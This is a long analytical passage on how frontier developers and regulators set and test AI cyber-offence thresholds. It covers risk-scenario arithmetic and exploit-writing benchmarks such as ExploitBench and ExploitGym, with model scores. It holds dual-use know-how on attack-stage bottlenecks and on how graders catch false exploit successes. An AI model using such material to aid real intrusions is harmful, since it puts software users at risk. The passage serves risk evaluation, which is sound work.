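OpenAI also says that some of its tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that a high score does not prove it has. It therefore treats a result as a lower bound on ability, and has sometimes assumed that a model crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out.

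Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one cyber level, called Cyber uplift level 1. A model reaches it by providing "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with the model than in a world without generative AI. The level does not specify a type of attacker, a degree of autonomy or a kind of target, whereas the equivalent level for chemical and biological weapons specifies attackers with low to medium resources.

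Google DeepMind uses test results and expert opinion to set "alert thresholds", which are meant to trigger before a model reaches the capability level. When one triggers, staff examine how close the model is to that level. If they find it still distant and the risk acceptable, they may move the alert threshold. This is sensible if the threshold was badly placed, but an outsider would need to see the reasoning to know that it was.

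The company uses a different comparison when it decides whether to release a model. It may consider whether other public models are similarly capable and poorly safeguarded, in which case releasing its own would add little risk. A model that provides severe uplift compared with a world without AI could therefore still be acceptable to release if a rival's model already provides that uplift.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, for novel ones, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and for automated research, but none for cyber offence. Anthropic covers that risk in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to meet California's law. A reader of only the better-known policy might conclude that the company had no procedure for cyber offence, or that a model with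 a strong ability to write exploits had passed every test it faced.

| Threshold | Attacker assumed | Autonomy | Target | How measurable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | None; "small organizations" in the tier written for the Code | Automates whole operations, or discovery and exploitation | "Reasonably hardened" for whole operations | Partly; "bottlenecks" and "operationally relevant" need judgement |
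| OpenAI, Critical: zero-days | None | Complete | Many hardened critical systems | Testable in principle, but "many" has no number |
| OpenAI, Critical: novel attacks | Someone who supplies a goal | Nearly complete | Hardened | Experts must judge what is novel |
| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | None | Not specified | Not specified | Needs an estimate of harm |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | No cyber threshold | – | – | – |

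A third invented model, Plover, turns almost any newly published patch into a working exploit within an hour. It can't find unknown flaws, and a person has to choose the targets and run the rest of the attack. Plover is clearly not Critical. It also matches neither of OpenAI's examples for High, because it doesn't automate a whole operation or the discovery of flaws. But those are only examples of removing a bottleneck, and a reviewer could reasonably say that Plover removes one.

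Plover could reach Google DeepMind's level despite its lack of autonomy, because the level depends on how much additional harm its users would cause. That harm might be severe if companies take weeks to install patches, but if they all began patching within minutes, Plover could drop below the level without any change to the model. None of the thresholds in Anthropic's main policy would apply to Plover.

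A model could also meet OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. It might find and exploit zero-days in many hardened industrial systems without help, but at a cost only a few governments would pay, and those governments can already do the same. The model would meet OpenAI's zero-day condition, which doesn't mention cost, but Google DeepMind could fairly conclude that it adds little expected harm. A headline that a model has "crossed the cyber threshold" therefore means little unless the reader knows whose threshold it was and which condition the model met.

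### The legal position in late 2026

The major developers began signing the Code in summer 2025. Anthropic announced that it intended to sign, and the Commission's list of signatories that August also included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Meta must still show by other means that it meets the duties in Article 55 for any model they cover.

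The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. Through the AI Office, it can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers must make models released before August 2025 comply by August 2027. The recent postponement of Article 15 applies to high-risk systems and does not change these dates.

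The AI Office's ability to use these powers depends partly on its staff. In 2025, the Code's lead drafters called for the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and complained that its existing staff were too busy with deadlines to follow developments at the frontier. A regulator with staff this busy would struggle to repeat a developer's exploit tests and might have to rely on the Model Report.

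In the United States, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risk, but does not require any particular cyber test. Its definition of the risk is also narrower than the Code's. For cyber, it covers an attack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A case in which a model writes an exploit and a criminal then runs the attack fits the Code's description of cyber offence much better than California's.

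Congress has not required cyber testing. Federal testing has relied on agreements such as those Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024, which gave the government's AI testing institute access to major models before and after release. Anthropic (2026) has proposed legally requiring developers to test the most capable models for catastrophic risks and to engage outside evaluators. In Britain, AISI tests models extensively but has no regulation to enforce, so its access depends on the developers' cooperation.

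### Whether a capability tier measures risk

The case for tiers is mostly practical. A developer can test a model's abilities before release, whereas evidence of harm arrives afterwards, when it may be too late to withdraw the model. Tiers also require the company to decide in advance which safeguards each ability needs. Without them, it would choose its safety standard just before launch, under pressure from customers waiting for a finished product.

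The objection is that a capability tier is only a proxy for risk. Expected harm depends on how many people attempt attacks, how often they succeed and how much damage each success causes, and a capability test helps estimate only the success rate. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year with Heron against programs like the sandboxed Larch, succeed in 10 per cent, and cause €20,000 of damage each time. The yearly loss is €20 million. Safeguards that stop 95 per cent of the attempts would cut the loss to €1 million, and publishing the model for anyone to download might raise it to several times €20 million, but neither would change Heron's capability tier.

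I would not want a developer to respond to this by replacing tiers with the sum, because the sum relies on guesses about how many criminals would use Heron and what they would attack.

 The success rate is the one figure in it that somebody has measured.

Under Measure 3.4 of the Code, developers must estimate probability and severity and take the result into account in their decisions, although their risk tiers need not include it. Google DeepMind's level is close to a statement of risk because it is defined in terms of expected harm, so no benchmark can show that a model has reached it. Google DeepMind accepts that its assessments will often be partly subjective. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version, objects that the company still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. OpenAI's conditions are easier to test but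 provide less information about how much damage would follow if a model met them.

Anthropic has moved away from fixed tests altogether. When it revised its policy in 2024, it explained that predefined tests can miss new dangers or trigger warnings too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. Its current policy calls instead for a strong argument that the risk is low. Anthropic acknowledges that, with this flexibility, one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

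## Describing how exploitation could lead to large-scale harm

To estimate how much harm Heron's exploit writing could cause, an assessor first writes a risk scenario, which the Code requires anyway, and then judges how likely the scenario is and how much damage it would do.

Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, define a scenario by the type of attack, the ability that makes it possible, the attacker and the outcome. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a study led by the research group SaferAI, use the attacker, the target and the sequence of events between them. A scenario for Larch could combine the two:

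| Part | Larch scenario (invented) |
|---|---|
| Actor | A criminal group of ten experienced people with a budget of €1 million |
| Target | Small companies that have not installed Larch's March patch |
| What the model supplies | A reliable exploit within a day of the patch, which would otherwise take the group weeks |
| Steps to harm | Find companies that run Larch, exploit it, move to the file servers, encrypt the files, demand a ransom |
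| Scale | About 2,500 companies in a year, at about €200,000 each |

The Larch scenario is specific enough that someone could show it is wrong. For instance, if most small companies keep their Larch server separate from their other machines, the third step fails and the group gets only photographs. This makes the scenario more useful than the claim that "criminals could use AI to attack companies", which would be true whatever Heron scored.

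The choice of actor matters because weak attackers far outnumber strong ones. Halstead and Righetti estimate, from a small survey, that there are about a million hobbyist hackers, 10,000 to 100,000 individual professionals, 100 to 1,000 groups like the one in the table, and a few dozen capable states. A model that gave individual professionals an ability now confined to criminal groups would multiply the number of attackers who have it by roughly a hundred.

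### Novices, experts and autonomous agents

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways a model could increase harm. The model can give people skills they lack, so a hobbyist who could never have exploited Larch now can. It can speed up people who already have those skills, so a criminal group writes an exploit every day instead of every month. Or it can act as an autonomous agent and attack hundreds of companies at once, in which case the number of skilled people no longer limits the number of attacks.

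A human uplift study tests the first two by comparing people who have a model with people who do not. RAND, a US research organisation, ran one for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Half of the 157 participants had access to AI models of the time, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest of three complete attacks, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with access among novices and 5 points higher among more technical participants, though the gains on complete attacks were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI, so the study could show little about uplift on them.

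Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack, which suggests that the models mainly helped them get started. Half of the participants with access to the models ran into refusals, so the trial measured the models with some safeguards on.

The results for chatbot users soon became a poor guide to the risk. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes how RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that can run commands itself, using the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the full set cost less than $20. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge. A novice with such an agent doesn't need to gain any skill, so an assessor who studied only chatbot users would have missed most of the danger.

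A competition run by Hack The Box, a security training company, provides some evidence of how AI agents affect experts' performance. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports that 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams gained a lot from the agents, while less skilled teams did less well. Teams were not randomly assigned agents, so those with agents may have differed in other ways too.

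Autonomous attacks would probably hit badly defended targets first. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a 2026 policy analysis, notes that human operators can spend days or weeks on a single campaign, much of that time looking for a way in. An agent could repeat a known method against many networks without that labour.

### Finding the bottleneck

Suppose an attack has the four stages described earlier: access, exploitation, movement and effect. The success rates below are illustrative, and each applies only if the previous stage succeeded.

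| | Access | Exploitation | Movement | Effect | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a model | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6% |
| Model improves movement | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.1% |
| Model improves exploitation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.3% |

The attacker must succeed at every stage, so the rates multiply, and exploitation is the bottleneck. Raising the exploitation rate from 0.05 to 0.5 makes the whole attack ten times as likely to succeed, while raising the movement rate from 0.5 to 0.9 makes it only 1.8 times as likely. Even if the other three stages never failed, an attacker with the original exploitation rate would succeed just 5 per cent of the time.

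Once the probability of successful exploitation reaches 0.5, exploitation is no harder than the other stages, and perfecting it could at most double the attacker's overall chance of success. From then on, assessors should worry at least as much about models getting better at moving through networks as about further gains in exploitation.

A 2017 leak gives some idea of what happens when this bottleneck disappears. A group called the Shadow Brokers published powerful exploits developed by the US National Security Agency. Within two months, attackers had used them in WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms (programs that spread by themselves from machine to machine). Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. They conclude that the main technical obstacle to creating such worms is obtaining an "elite exploit", their term for one that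 needs no action by the victim, gives extensive control and works on more than 10 million systems.

Both of those attacks are widely attributed to states, so they don't show what a lone hacker would do with an elite exploit. Halstead and Righetti's better evidence on that point comes from 1998 to 2005, when security was weaker and individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of machines.

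### Bottlenecks in cost

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind look for the stages of an attack that are most expensive for attackers. They argue that advanced attacks have been rare partly because some stages need months of expert work, and that the main danger from AI is that it could sharply reduce those costs. They compare their method to measuring inflation, with a "basket" of typical attacks in place of groceries.

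The researchers chose seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks, based on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Ten of Google's offensive-security experts then estimated the cost of 13 major attacks from 2010 onwards, such as Stuxnet and SolarWinds. For each of seven attack phases, they estimated the working days and money a typical Google security expert would need without AI. The researchers converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year, and counted a phase as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10 per cent of the total cost.

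Weaponization, the preparation of the tools for an attack, took 36 per cent of the resources on average and was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 attacks. Reconnaissance took 19 per cent. Exploitation took just under 10 per cent, but much of the work of writing exploits probably falls under weaponization.

The two methods can give quite different answers because one adds the costs of each stage and the other multiplies the success rates. If a model made weaponization free, an attacker could launch about 1.6 times as many attacks for the same money, compared with only 1.1 times as many if it made exploitation free. But these figures apply only to attackers who can already complete every stage at some price. A model that writes exploits makes an attack possible for a hobbyist who can't write one at all.

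The researchers then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 unpublished challenges aimed at the bottlenecks. It solved 11, with success rates of 40 per cent in operational security, such as avoiding detection, and only 6 per cent in vulnerability exploitation. Current models are far stronger, so the scores now matter less than the paper's advice to test evasion and persistence (keeping access to a system after a break-in) as well as exploitation. The paper proposes a score for how much a model cuts an attacker's costs, but its results are mostly solve rates, and it does not estimate the savings in dollars.

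### Adding attempts, attackers and damage

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives this formula for the harm that a model adds by a single route:

added harm = (N₁ × P₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

N is the number of attempts a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm from each success. The figures marked 1 describe the world with the model, and those marked 0 the world without it. Murray and colleagues split N into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes. With illustrative numbers, the Larch scenario comes out like this:

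| Input | Without the model | With the model | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 200 | 400 | Guess |
| Attempts per group each year | 50 | 100 | Guess |
| Success per attempt | 0.625% | 6.25% | Tests for exploitation, estimates for the other stages |
| Harm per success | €200,000 | €200,000 | Rough estimate from past cases |
| Harm per year | €12.5 million | €500 million | |

The added harm is €487.5 million a year. Better exploits raise the estimate tenfold, and the two guesses about criminals' behaviour raise it a further fourfold. If the number of groups, the attempts per group and the harm per success could each be three times too high or too low, the €500 million could be anything from about €19 million to €13.5 billion.

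Real inputs can be even less certain. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) cites an earlier report in which estimates of the cost of offensive operations varied by a factor of a million.

### Expert estimates and simulation

Murray and colleagues tried to fill in such a table for nine scenarios, from phishing by hobbyists to espionage by the most capable states. They first used historical data and expert review to set a baseline in which attackers get no real help from AI. To estimate an attack's chance of success, they used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 "tactics", such as initial access and lateral movement. They estimated the chance of succeeding at each necessary tactic, given success at the one before, and multiplied the results.

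To connect these numbers to test scores, they then asked what each input would become if attackers had a model able to solve a particular task from Cybench or BountyBench, two collections of 40 security tasks each. Nine human experts answered for one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For this scenario alone, each expert made 50 estimates, giving a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence for each. The experts discussed their answers in a workshop and then revised them, a procedure known as a Delphi study.

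For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts. They combined the answers using a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a value for every input from one expert's stated ranges and multiplies the values together. This produces a spread of possible yearly losses.

With the best models of late 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios. The main cause varied by scenario and was either more attackers, more successful attacks or more damage. Expected losses fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts wrote that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But they also tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the averages, so the fall may be partly a side effect of the method.

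Human and simulated experts both assessed the small-company scenario. Their probability estimates differed by only 6 per cent on average, but the simulated experts' figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. The humans' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts'. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and think the comparisons between scenarios and inputs are more useful.

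Halstead and Righetti's 2026 worm study uses far fewer inputs, because simple forecasting models often do as well as complicated ones when data are scarce. For each of five classes of attacker, they multiply the chance that the class can launch a damaging worm by the chance that at least one member is willing, then calculate the chance that at least one class attacks. If two classes had chances of 10 and 20 per cent, the combined chance would be 1 − (0.9 × 0.8), or 28 per cent. If an attack would cause $10 billion in damage, the expected loss would be $2.8 billion.

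One estimate puts the added expected damage from the first major worm at roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year if anyone could download a model that enabled a quarter of individual professional hackers to develop elite exploits within three months. This assumes that the model would not also help defenders.

A reader of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong about SaferAI's method, doubted that building up an estimate from test scores is worth the effort. The reader guessed that experts would do better by estimating the yearly harm directly from everything known about a model. Halstead and Righetti tried both approaches. Direct estimates put the risk at three to five times the baseline, and the two approaches broadly agreed on the order of magnitude. This agreement only modestly supports either approach, since many of the same people answered both sets of questions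 after reading the same briefing. Estimating the inputs separately has the advantage of letting experts see where they disagree. In this survey, they disagreed mainly about how willing states would be to attack and how capable mid-level attackers are.

### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

Multiplying the separately measured success rates of each attack stage gives the wrong answer if they all depend on a shared factor, such as the strength of the target's security. Suppose half of all companies have weak security and half have strong security. An attacker succeeds at each of three stages 90 per cent of the time against the weak companies and 10 per cent of the time against the strong ones. The average success rate at every stage is 50 per cent, so simple multiplication gives 12.5 per cent for the whole attack. The true figure is about 36.5 per cent, because an attacker who gets through the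 first stage is probably inside a weak company, where each remaining stage also succeeds 90 per cent of the time.

Murray and colleagues avoid this error in principle by asking how likely each step is to succeed if the previous one did. They show these links in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which probabilities depend on which others. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) also proposes using such networks to set risk thresholds. But experts find conditional questions harder to answer, and a benchmark that tests only exploitation doesn't provide these conditional probabilities.

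Attackers can also go round a bottleneck. Suppose the criminals in the four-stage example could use a stolen password in place of an exploit, and that this worked 30 per cent of the time. If the two methods were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be 0.3 + 0.05 − (0.3 × 0.05), or 33.5 per cent. If a model raised the exploit's success rate from 5 to 50 per cent, that combined chance would rise to 65 per cent, so the model would roughly double the attackers' success instead of multiplying it by ten. An assessor should therefore check how else attackers could get in before calling exploitation the bottleneck.

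Defenders will also adapt. Murray and colleagues left this response out of their models because they expected that attackers would probably adopt AI faster. Halstead and Righetti's risk model covers only the first major worm, because that attack might inspire copycats or prompt companies to improve their security. Lohn collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and found no single answer to which side AI would help. The Larch calculation also does not account for the number of potential victims. It implies 2,500 successful attacks a year, but if only 2,000 companies ran an unpatched copy, criminals could reach that total only by attacking some of them more than once.

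Expert estimates can also go out of date quickly. Halstead and Righetti asked when AI would enable a quarter of individual professional hackers to develop elite exploits. The median expert said 2031, and the median "superforecaster", someone with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, said 2029. They finished collecting answers in January 2026, but by the time they published, they described both forecasts as conservative because Claude Mythos Preview had arrived.

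### What an assessor can still use

Comparing levels of harm requires fewer guesses than estimating total harm. If Heron changes only the exploitation rate, the yearly harm rises tenfold whether there are 50 criminal groups or 5,000, because the number of groups cancels out of the ratio. An assessor can therefore say that one ability matters more than another without knowing how many criminal groups there are.

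The calculation can also start from an unacceptable level of harm and work back to the number of attempts needed to cause it. Suppose a developer considers €1 billion of harm a year unacceptable. With the model, each attempt in the Larch scenario causes €12,500 of harm on average, so reaching that level would take 80,000 attempts a year, or 800 groups making 100 each. Halstead and Righetti's survey suggests that only 100 to 1,000 such groups exist, so most of them would probably have to take up this one attack. A security expert can judge whether that is plausible more easily than they can answer an abstract question about expected harm.

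A scenario also helps assessors choose tests. Aguirre and colleagues recommend concentrating on bottleneck tasks, where a small improvement could quickly lead to more successful attacks. For the Larch scenario, assessors should first test whether Heron can turn the March patch into a reliable exploit within a day. If it can, they should then start Heron on the captured server and measure how often it reaches the company's files.

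## Testing whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit

The Larch scenario calls for a test of whether Heron can turn the March patch into a reliable exploit within a day. The assessors must first decide what to give Heron and what it must produce to pass. Published tests differ so much on these two points that Claude Mythos Preview solved every task in one and about 17 per cent of the tasks in another.

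### What the model receives and what it must produce

Anything the assessors hand over is work that the model no longer has to do.

| Heron receives | Work it can skip | Attackers who would have this |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the flaw | Deciding what kind of mistake to look for | Anyone who reads the public CVE record |
| The March patch | Finding the faulty lines | Anyone, if Larch's makers publish their code |
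| Larch's source code | Working out from the compiled program what it does | Anyone, if Larch is open source; otherwise insiders and thieves |
| A picture that crashes Larch | Reaching and triggering the flaw | Attackers who made one or found one online |

The inputs a model should be given depend on what the attackers in the scenario would have. Criminals who read the March patch on the day it appears may also have the source code, but they have no crashing picture unless somebody has published one. Supplying the picture would therefore overstate what Heron could do for these criminals, and withholding the patch would understate it. The two inputs can overlap, as Lee and Brumley note that many V8 patches come with an automated test that already triggers the flaw to some extent.

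Giving the model a lot of help makes sense when a test is meant to rule out a danger. If Heron can't exploit Larch even with the source code, the patch and a picture that crashes the program, it is very unlikely to manage with less. But if Heron succeeds with this help, it may still be unable to do so without it, so an assessor who wants to show that a danger exists should give the model no more than a real attacker would have.

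The result a test requires matters as much as the inputs it provides. Testers have counted a crash, an exploit primitive, arbitrary code execution or a sum of stolen money as success.

### Puzzles, web flaws and crashes

Much of the early evidence about models' hacking ability came from puzzles, such as the 40 capture-the-flag tasks that Cybench takes from past competitions. Most are small programs with planted flaws. The hardest took human teams nearly 25 hours, according to the website AI World. But an attacker trying to break into a browser has to understand a program of millions of lines, with no guarantee that there is a way in.

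Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 17 per cent of the tasks in Cybench. Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of them when given 30 tries at each, and Anthropic then declared the test saturated. Mythos Preview later solved every task on the first attempt.

CVE-Bench tests agents on 40 real, critical-severity flaws in web applications. An agent typically succeeds by reading a private file or copying a database. Lee and Brumley describe this as essentially a single step, in which the agent either gets the data or doesn't, and never has to build one primitive on top of another. When the benchmark came out in 2025, the best agents exploited only 13 per cent of the flaws. By the time of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had stopped using both CVE-Bench and its own collection of capture-the-flag exercises because its models' scores were too close to the maximum to be informative.

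CyberGym, an earlier collection by some of the researchers behind ExploitGym, is much larger, with 1,507 flaws from 188 software projects. An agent receives a program's source code and a description of the flaw, and must write an input that triggers it. In the Larch example, the agent would have to make the picture that crashes the server. Such an input is a proof of concept, so even a perfect score would not show that a model could write an exploit.

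CyberGym's marking rule can also fail a model that triggers the right flaw. An input passes if it crashes the program before the patch and not after it. Suppose Heron makes a picture that triggers the right flaw in Larch, but also triggers a second flaw nearby that the patch left in place. Larch still crashes after the patch, so Heron fails. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEC-bench Pro*, applied a rule of this kind to 464 successes that they had confirmed by other means, and it rejected 204 of them. The strongest models lost the most successes because they had the most to begin with.

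Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, but Epoch AI points out that many of the benchmarks first used to compare them were nearly saturated and hid the gap. The gap became visible after two harder tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, appeared in May 2026.

### ExploitBench: how far a model gets

ExploitBench tests agents on 41 patched flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, with the engine's normal defences on. For each flaw, the agent receives the source code with its history up to the fix, a short description, the patch, prebuilt vulnerable and patched versions of V8, and ordinary debugging tools, but no proof of concept. The agent must write a script that a malicious web page could contain, and a grading program checks which of 16 abilities the script demonstrates.

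The table gives the number of abilities in each of the five tiers, and the number of flaws on which three models reached that tier in at least one of three attempts.

| Tier | Abilities | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the faulty code | 2 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggering the flaw | 3 | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Primitives confined to the sandbox | 4 | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| General primitives | 5 | 21 | 2 | 0 |
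| Taking control | 2 | 18 | 1 | 0 |

To reach the first tier, a model needs to do little more than read the patch. A special build of V8 records which lines ran, and the grader compares them with the lines the patch changed.

For the second tier, the grader runs the script on both the vulnerable and the patched version. A script that crashes only the vulnerable version has almost certainly triggered the intended flaw. If both versions crash, perhaps because the script used up all the memory, the crash doesn't show that the script triggered the flaw, so the script gets no credit.

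A crash cannot show that an exploit has gained a primitive, so the grader sets small challenges for the middle tiers. To test whether an exploit can read memory, the grader stores a random number at some location and asks the exploit to return it. Inside the sandbox, the number is one of about four billion possibilities, so a guess is almost certain to fail. To test whether an exploit can write memory, the grader picks a value and checks whether the exploit has put it in the right place.

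The top tier consists of two abilities. The first is diverting V8 to an address the grader has just chosen at random. The second, arbitrary code execution, is running code that performs a specific harmless action with a random label. V8 never performs this action on its own in the relevant part of the program, so the action is good evidence that the attacker's code ran.

An ability must work in all three rounds, with memory rearranged each time. The grader therefore rejects a common false success, in which a model observes a memory address once and hard-codes it into its script. Lee and Brumley audited 615 runs and found 429 submissions with hard-coded addresses, none of which had earned credit. The rule also rejects some real exploits that work only part of the time.

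The grading doesn't use an AI model, so two assessors who submit the same script should get the same result. But the checks depend on the internals of V8, so anyone who wanted an equivalent test for Larch would have to design new checks.

#### Turning sixteen abilities into a score

OpenAI gives each model five attempts at every flaw. If any attempt achieves arbitrary code execution, the model scores 16 out of 16 for that flaw. Otherwise, its score for the flaw is the number of different abilities it showed across the five attempts, divided by 16. The model's overall score is the average over all the flaws.

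Suppose the test had only two flaws, and Heron took full control through one and showed six of the 16 abilities on the other. It would score 100 per cent (16/16) on the first and 37.5 per cent (6/16) on the second. Its overall score would be the average, 68.75 per cent, even though it wrote a complete exploit for only half the flaws.

The partial credit makes the score sensitive to progress, but it can hide how many flaws a model fully exploited, which is what a risk assessor most needs to know. The first three tiers contain nine abilities, and a model that showed all nine on every flaw would score 56.25 per cent without escaping V8's sandbox. A clearly more dangerous model, which took full control through 23 of the 41 flaws and achieved nothing on the other 18, would score 56.1 per cent. A model could even reach 87.5 per cent without taking control of anything, so any published score below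 100 per cent should come with the number of complete exploits.

Lee and Brumley's public ExploitBench leaderboard instead reports the average number of abilities a model shows per attempt, a measure Epoch AI also plots. If Heron fully exploited a flaw in one of three attempts, showing all 16 abilities, and showed four in each of the others, its leaderboard average for that flaw would be (16 + 4 + 4) ÷ 3 = 8, or 50 per cent. OpenAI's method would give 100 per cent. The leaderboard average is more useful for judging reliability, while OpenAI's method is more useful for estimating the most a persistent attacker could achieve. In May 2026, Mythos Preview's two leaderboard entries averaged 9.90 and 9.55 abilities out of 16, or about 60 per cent. Because the measures differ, that figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's scores for its own models.

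#### Results up to GPT-6 Astra

Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws in its standard runs and on 16 in the runs with reminders to keep working. Cheng and colleagues combine the two sets of runs and report 21 different flaws exploited, so Mythos Preview must have exploited 13 in both sets and eight in only one. Because the results varied this much, more attempts would probably have raised the total further.

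The quality of some of these exploits surprised Seunghyun Lee, one of ExploitBench's two creators. For one flaw, the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked nearly every time. Lee had once discussed the same approach with the person who wrote a known exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex.

Mythos Preview's standard attempts cost $204 each on average. Three attempts at each of 41 flaws come to about $25,000, or roughly $1,400 for each of the 18 flaws it fully exploited. Google pays $10,000 to the first person to exploit one. This rough comparison suggests that the model's costs were already well below what this work is worth to a defender.

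GPT-5.5 came closest among the publicly available models. In the standard harness it got as far as diverting V8 on one flaw, and in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, it completed that exploit in an attempt that cost $17.80. The weaker models' results also depended heavily on the kind of flaw. These models did best on flaws in V8's handling of WebAssembly, a format for running compiled programs in a browser, and built no primitives from flaws in V8's optimising compiler. Mythos Preview succeeded on both kinds. A different mix of flaws could therefore change the weaker models' scores substantially.

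OpenAI soon released a public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which it described as competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while producing about a third as much text. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its newer model, reports scores of 78.5 per cent for Sol, 70 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 100 per cent for Astra. A perfect score is easier to interpret than the others because, under OpenAI's rules, it requires arbitrary code execution on all 41 tasks. However, OpenAI warns that Astra's familiarity with old flaws may have inflated the result.

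A perfect score still covers a fairly narrow task, since Astra never had to find a flaw. Lee and Brumley also leave out an attacker's next steps, such as adding a useful payload, avoiding detection and coping with a slightly different version of V8 from the one tested. They caution against reading the scores as the success rate of real attacks.

#### The refreshed version

Because ExploitBench was saturated, OpenAI built a new version from 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training cutoff. The flaws affect 13 stable Chrome releases from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39.0 per cent and Sol 5.5 per cent.

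The fall from 100 to 39 per cent cannot all be attributed to the unfamiliar flaws, because OpenAI also changed the target and now tests for code execution in official releases of Chrome for Linux as well as in V8. The headline figure is now the rate of code execution, so a model no longer earns more than half marks for demonstrating nine of 16 abilities. Some of the 20 flaws may not permit code execution under the test's conditions, in which case no model could reach 100 per cent.

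Sol's score also needs adjusting, because OpenAI says the 5.5 per cent partly resulted from the 300-turn limit, which ordinary customers would not face. Sol scored 11.5 per cent when it ran into fewer limits. Astra is about seven times as successful as Sol by the first figure and about 3.4 times as successful by the second. The smaller ratio is safer to quote, and it is still a large jump between two models from the same company.

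Astra also found two zero-days during these runs and used them in its exploits. The refreshed test is more useful to an assessor than the original, because later models still have room to improve and their developers can rebuild it every few months from newly disclosed flaws. However, the test is small, so a single flaw changes the score by five percentage points.

### ExploitGym: many programs, with and without defences

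ExploitGym covers far more software. Its 898 flaws include 520 in ordinary programs and libraries from 161 projects, 185 in V8, and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent receives the source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. In CyberGym, producing such an input is the agent's goal. Wang and colleagues withhold the patch by default.

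The agent passes if it retrieves the secret flag from a separate running copy of the program and an AI judge finds that it used the intended flaw. Wang and colleagues checked two such judges against 58 attempts that researchers had labelled by hand. One judge matched all 58 labels, and the other matched 56.

Wang and colleagues did the main runs with a two-hour limit and with both the developers' safeguards and the standard defences turned off. They then repeated each successful run with the standard defences on.

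| Intended successes | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | All (898) | Still succeeded with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 0 |

Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw ten times as often as Opus 4.6, an earlier model from the same developer. It captured 226 flags, but the judge found that 69 of those attempts had used some other flaw, which leaves 157 that used the intended one. A software maker who wants to know how serious a particular bug is needs the lower figure. The 226 may be a better measure of how useful the model is to a criminal, who doesn't care which flaw works, although some of the other flaws exist only in old versions of the software.

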